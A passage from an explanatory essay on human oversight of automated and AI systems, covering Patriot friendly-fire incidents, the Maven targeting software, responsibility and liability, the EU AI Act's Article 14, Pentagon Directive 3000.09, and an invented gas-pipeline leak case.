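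The case shows that a person placed between correct data and a weapon can introduce an error, though it doesn't show that an automatic system would have held fire. Aegis measured the aircraft's position and altitude correctly, but those readings alone were not enough to determine who was on board or what they intended. A system programmed to treat any unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship as hostile might also have fired.

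### The Patriot batteries

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft.

On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its Board of Inquiry in 2004. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes for another check. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's operators had little contact with the wider air-defence network.

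The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the threat had been real, and they had almost nothing to help them judge whether it was.

On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the radar had shown a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking a human would still have to approve firing. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, it could fire at once without further approval.

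The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within range of up to 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Iraq had fired few missiles. Even with a very small false-alarm rate, the system was therefore likely to kill someone, for the same reason that most alarms from the 10,000 plant sensors were false.

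The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. More authority alone wouldn't have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, who already had the power not to fire. They also needed working communications, a second way to identify the aircraft and training in when to doubt the system. (Automation bias, which "What happens to people who supervise automated systems" covers, made this harder.)

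Removing automation altogether would also have been risky, because a ballistic missile can leave a crew very little time to respond, and Patriot had handled the Iraqi missiles well. One option would be to let Patriot fire automatically at missiles but require human approval for aircraft. This works only if the software can tell the two apart, which it failed to do with the Tornado.

### Targets proposed by software

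Physics limits earthquake warning and missile defence to little time for review. For many planned military targets, the pace depends much more on how commanders organise the work. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines video, radar, satellite images and text on one screen and helps staff choose targets.

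A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. Having one screen saves staff from copying data between systems, as NASA's flight controllers once had to, but it could also leave them with fewer independent sources to check a proposed target against.

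Officials say this arrangement keeps a human in the loop. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told Bloomberg News in February 2024 that every step involving AI ended with a human check. At the time, Central Command used Maven mainly to find possible targets. It had tested software that recommended an order of attack and the best weapon, but found that the software did worse than people.

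The software's role has since grown. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that a newer tool aims to give commanders fresh target options "within seconds". The tool shortens the time needed to propose a target, but a person still needs just as long to check it.

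*Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. One officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it.

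Published accuracy figures are scarcer. Bloomberg reported in the same article that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those figures are nearly three years old. Current software is probably much better, but no comparable official figures seem to be public for the 2026 system. The Bloomberg figures also cover only how often a tank is correctly identified. A commander also needs to know whether the object is a lawful target and who is near it, which is harder to judge.

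In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes how the software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but if the survivor's account is right, people wrongly interpreted it as a threat.

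Defenders of such systems say that speed matters in war because targets move and delay can get soldiers killed. They also say that better data make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. People can also misread what they see when they have plenty of time. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a car by drone for about eight hours and then killed ten civilians. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other errors.

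However, evidence that Maven has reduced such harm is lacking. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no sign that harm fell or accuracy improved. This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths, because the White House had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the military was carrying out more of them. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outsiders can't compare them with other strikes.

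Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure human control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Bono's trial gives this concern some support, since security analysts often accepted the AI agent's wrong verdicts. But those analysts were reviewing email rather than military targets, and no published trial appears to have measured how often targeting officers catch Maven's mistakes.

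Faster approval can also increase the total number of errors without making any single decision worse. Suppose that 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong and the officer catches half of those. At 30 targets an hour, the officer wrongly approves about one every 80 minutes, and at 80 an hour, about one every 30 minutes. The error rate per target hasn't changed, but more people will die by mistake if the military attacks every target it approves.

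The delay calculation gives different answers for different targets. A mobile missile launcher may move or fire within minutes, so a long check can be expensive. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, and an extra hour spent finding out who is inside costs much less. Approving both in 45 seconds saves staff time, but for the building there is no deadline like the one that rules out human approval in ShakeAlert. (The legal rules on weapons and human oversight are a subject of "Who is responsible for the decision".)

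## Who is responsible for the decision

An officer who approves 80 targets an hour may catch few of the software's mistakes, but the military can name a person who approved each strike. Many people think this matters in itself. Their argument doesn't depend on how accurate the officer is, so it would still apply if the software improved.

The argument for having a person make the decision is roughly that someone should have to answer for it if it causes serious harm. On this view, a machine can't do so because it has no money to compensate the victims and punishing it would achieve nothing.

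The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They show that a person or organisation must answer for what the machine does, but whoever answers for it need not approve each action. For example, the engineer who set the "danger" limit on a pump can answer for a shutdown that happens while they are asleep.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the usual way of assigning responsibility doesn't work for machines that learn. Nobody can predict every output of a trained network, as engineers can with a simple rule, so it seems unfair to blame its developers or users for a particular mistake. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007 and concluded that it is wrong to use one if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

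The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. Nobody could have predicted which patients' diagnoses DeepRhythmAI would miss, but the heart study measured a rate of 3.2 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients. A clinic that adopts the network knowing this rate has accepted those misses and can answer for the choice. The gap is wider when nobody has measured the error rate, or when conditions have changed since it was measured.

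### Liability, reasons and blame

People use "responsible" for several different things, and each requires a different amount of control and knowledge.

Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face punishment. Under strict liability, a company that runs something dangerous pays for the harm it causes even if the company took every precaution. Negligence requires more. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

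$$B < P \times L$$

A person is negligent in this sense only if they could have taken the precaution and a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen the harm.

A duty to give reasons requires explaining a decision to the people it affects. Someone who had no part in the decision can give that explanation if the records are good enough. For example, a seismologist could use ESAL's audit trail to explain why the program had proposed an event. But an operator who approved a recommendation after a few seconds may have no reason to give except that the machine recommended it.

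Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people are morally to blame for an act only if they had a real chance to act differently and either knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had the authority to hold fire but almost nothing to help them judge whether they should.

| Kind of responsibility | Control it requires | Knowledge it requires | Can an organisation bear it? |
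|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Owning or running the system | None | Yes |
| Liability for negligence | Power to take a precaution | What a reasonable person would have foreseen | Yes |
| Duty to give reasons | Access to the records | The grounds for the decision | Yes |
| Moral blame | A real chance to act differently | What the person knew or should have found out | Philosophers disagree |

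People also take responsibility for harm they could hardly have foreseen. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

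Ramos mainly argues that people judge close ground combat better than software can, and one mistaken order doesn't support that. He acknowledges that software might have flagged contradictions in what he was hearing. But his story does show that a person can take responsibility for a mistake, even when it isn't clear that they were careless. Whether having someone do so is worth extra mistakes is a moral question that error rates can't settle.

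### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has the main duties. It must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It must also build in oversight measures where feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

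The provider must enable the overseers to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse any output and stop the system safely, for example with a stop button. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier system needs stronger measures.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

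Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the analysts in Bono's trial knew that the AI agent made mistakes and still missed many of them. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Skitka and colleagues found that two students working together did no better than one, but people who check separately should influence each other less.

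The most important part of the Act for sensor networks is Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. These include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Article 14 could therefore apply to a gas valve closed by a neural network but not to one closed by a fixed pressure limit. The exact boundary is still uncertain, and according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026.

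These duties don't yet apply to gas network operators. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

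### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

| Who | What the directive requires of them |
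|---|---|
| Military departments and other developers | Design for human judgement, test under realistic conditions, and provide an interface that shows the system's status and how to switch its functions on and off |
| People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |
| Senior Pentagon officials | Approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them |

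Each weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the directive covers users' understanding of the system's limits in realistic conditions.

One exception to the senior approvals covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle manually, as long as an operator supervises the weapons and the targets are objects such as missiles. Patriot would probably qualify when it defends a base.

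The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that "appropriate" has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous when it revised the directive. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only proposes targets, even if officers rarely reject its proposals.

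On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid update could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

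Congress has also passed a law on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that a Senate committee approved in June 2026. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what that requires, including a way to stop the weapon, enough data for its controllers to monitor it, and records of how it selected targets. It would also ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. The draft was not yet law when Liang wrote, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

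### The person nearest the accident

Rules like these assume that the person in charge of a system has some control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that this person often has very little control but takes the blame anyway. Elish called the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

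One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. Public accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors had iced over and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the plane in the control of pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

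A more recent case shows that those blamed for an accident are not always held legally liable. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against it. They did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

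The driver had some control, since she could have watched the road, so part of the blame seems fair. But Uber had given her the kind of job that people do badly, as Mackworth's clock experiment had shown 70 years earlier. Elish's cases can't show how often operators take too much of the blame, but an experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gives some support to her account. When people were given descriptions of crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, they tended to blame the driver more than the car.

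### Oversight that excuses bad systems

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whom to release before trial. He argued that the policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which people mostly can't do. Worse, an agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person checks it, and then blame that person when it fails.

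Good evidence supports the first part of Green's argument, including the experiments on automation bias in "What happens to people who supervise automated systems", but it doesn't hold everywhere. Analysts at the nuclear-test-ban organisation reject many events that the software proposes, and they have the waveforms, training and time to check them. A judge who sees only a risk score is much less able to tell whether it is right. The second part of Green's argument, about what agencies do with a weak safeguard, could be right even if oversight helps a little.

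Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In early work on remotely controlled machines, the loop consisted of sensor readings going to a controller and commands going back to the machine. Wilson and colleagues argue that most decision systems have no such return path, and that the phrase doesn't indicate what the person sees or whether they can change the outcome. They recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

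Wilson and colleagues' objection to the word "loop" applies less to pumps and pipelines. When a controller closes a valve, the pressure changes and the sensors measure the result, so there is a loop. The question about the person's effect still applies. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, but leave out that the pairs did better than people alone. A company that replaces an unaided person with a pair might therefore gain, even though the AI alone would do better still.

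The law can also reward organisations for adding a person who does little. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, had a similar weakness. The EU's highest court closed part of this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even if the lender makes the final choice.

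### Can oversight be more than a signature?

One reply to these critics is that organisations can design oversight properly and test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how regulators could test oversight under Article 14. A checklist costs little but can confirm only that a stop button exists, while an experiment can show whether people press it when they should. A company could insert into recorded data 50 known leaks that the software misses, and count how many its operators find. If they find 27, which would match the 54 percent rate of Bono's analysts, oversight corrects about half of such errors. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the software, the screens or the workload changed.

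Green would probably welcome such tests. He proposed that agencies show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and that the public be able to review their justification. So he and the defenders of oversight disagree mainly about how many systems would pass the tests.

Another reply is that people affected by a decision need someone to appeal to. This is a strong reason to have a person available, but that person needn't have made the original decision. A new reviewer is often better, because they have no mistake of their own to defend. An appeal also works only if someone can still reverse the decision, which is possible for a refused loan but not for a missile strike.

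The organisation can also be responsible. It usually has more control than the operator because it chooses the software, sets the thresholds and decides how many people to employ. The AI Act takes this approach, placing its duties on providers and deployers. For weapons, War on the Rocks places human accountability in the decision to authorise force before anyone launches the weapon.

That works well when the situation stays as the commander expected. Just Security describes a brigade sending a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation. The formation breaks up before the swarm arrives, and the swarm could start searching the area for individual tanks. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it isn't clear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The directive's limits on time and area help, but a large area still leaves the weapon to make many choices that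 nobody foresaw.

An organisation also has to do the work that its responsibility involves. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports on an audit of the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to follow this plan. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. These gaps weaken the claim that the organisation can make up for what an operator can't do, though they don't show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

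### A missed leak on a gas pipeline

An invented case shows how one kind of responsibility can exist without another. A German company runs a gas pipeline with pressure and flow sensors, and a neural network estimates the probability of a leak. The managers have decided that the valves should close at 5 percent. One night the pressure drops slightly. The network estimates a 2 percent probability of a leak and classifies the drop as a probable sensor fault. But the pipe is leaking, and an hour later the gas explodes and injures two people.

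Suppose that closing the valves costs €30,000 and would have prevented the explosion, and that a leak left alone costs €3 million on average. By Hand's formula, the burden of the precaution was €30,000 and the expected harm was

$$0.02 \times €3{,}000{,}000 = €60{,}000$$

The valves should therefore have closed. The break-even point was 1 percent, so the managers had set the limit five times too high. They might reply that the network's scores weren't true probabilities, but they would have to show that they had checked this. If only one in 1,000 readings with a score of 2 percent came from a real leak, the expected harm was €3,000 and leaving the valves open was reasonable.

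With a human in the loop, the software sends every doubtful reading to the operator on duty, and no valve closes until she agrees. She accepted the label "probable sensor fault" without comparing the gas entering the pipe with the gas leaving it, which would have revealed the leak. When asked why, she could only repeat the software's reasons. The decision was formally hers, but she received 240 such readings in an eight-hour shift, and checking them all at four minutes each would have taken 16 hours. She could have checked any one reading but not all of them, so most of the blame belongs to whoever planned her workload. With 60 readings a shift, the checks would have taken only four hours, and skipping one would be much harder to excuse.

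With a human on the loop, the software closes the valves itself above 5 percent, and the operator can close them at any time. That night the software did nothing, and no alarm drew her attention to the pressure. She could have overruled the software, but she didn't know there was a reason to. A stop button wouldn't have helped, because it would have halted the software and left the valves open. Unless she noticed the drop and ignored it, she is hardly to blame. The managers are more responsible, because they chose not to show her doubtful readings.

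In the fully automatic arrangement, no operator is on duty to take the blame. After an explosion, investigators would look first at the managers who chose the limit, the engineers who tested the network and the company that supplied it. If they kept good records, responsibility could be easier to trace than in an arrangement that requires an operator's approval. From December 2027, Article 26 would probably require the company using a new system of this kind, as its deployer, to assign someone to oversee it. That person could monitor the system's performance and be able to shut it down without having to approve each valve closure.

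The pipeline company's liability to the injured people changes little between the three arrangements, because German law makes the operator of a gas pipeline strictly liable for injuries the pipeline causes, up to a maximum amount. The injured people could find it harder to get an explanation, because the AI Act's right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI excludes critical infrastructure. They would probably have to rely on accident investigators or a court to find out why the limit was 5 percent.
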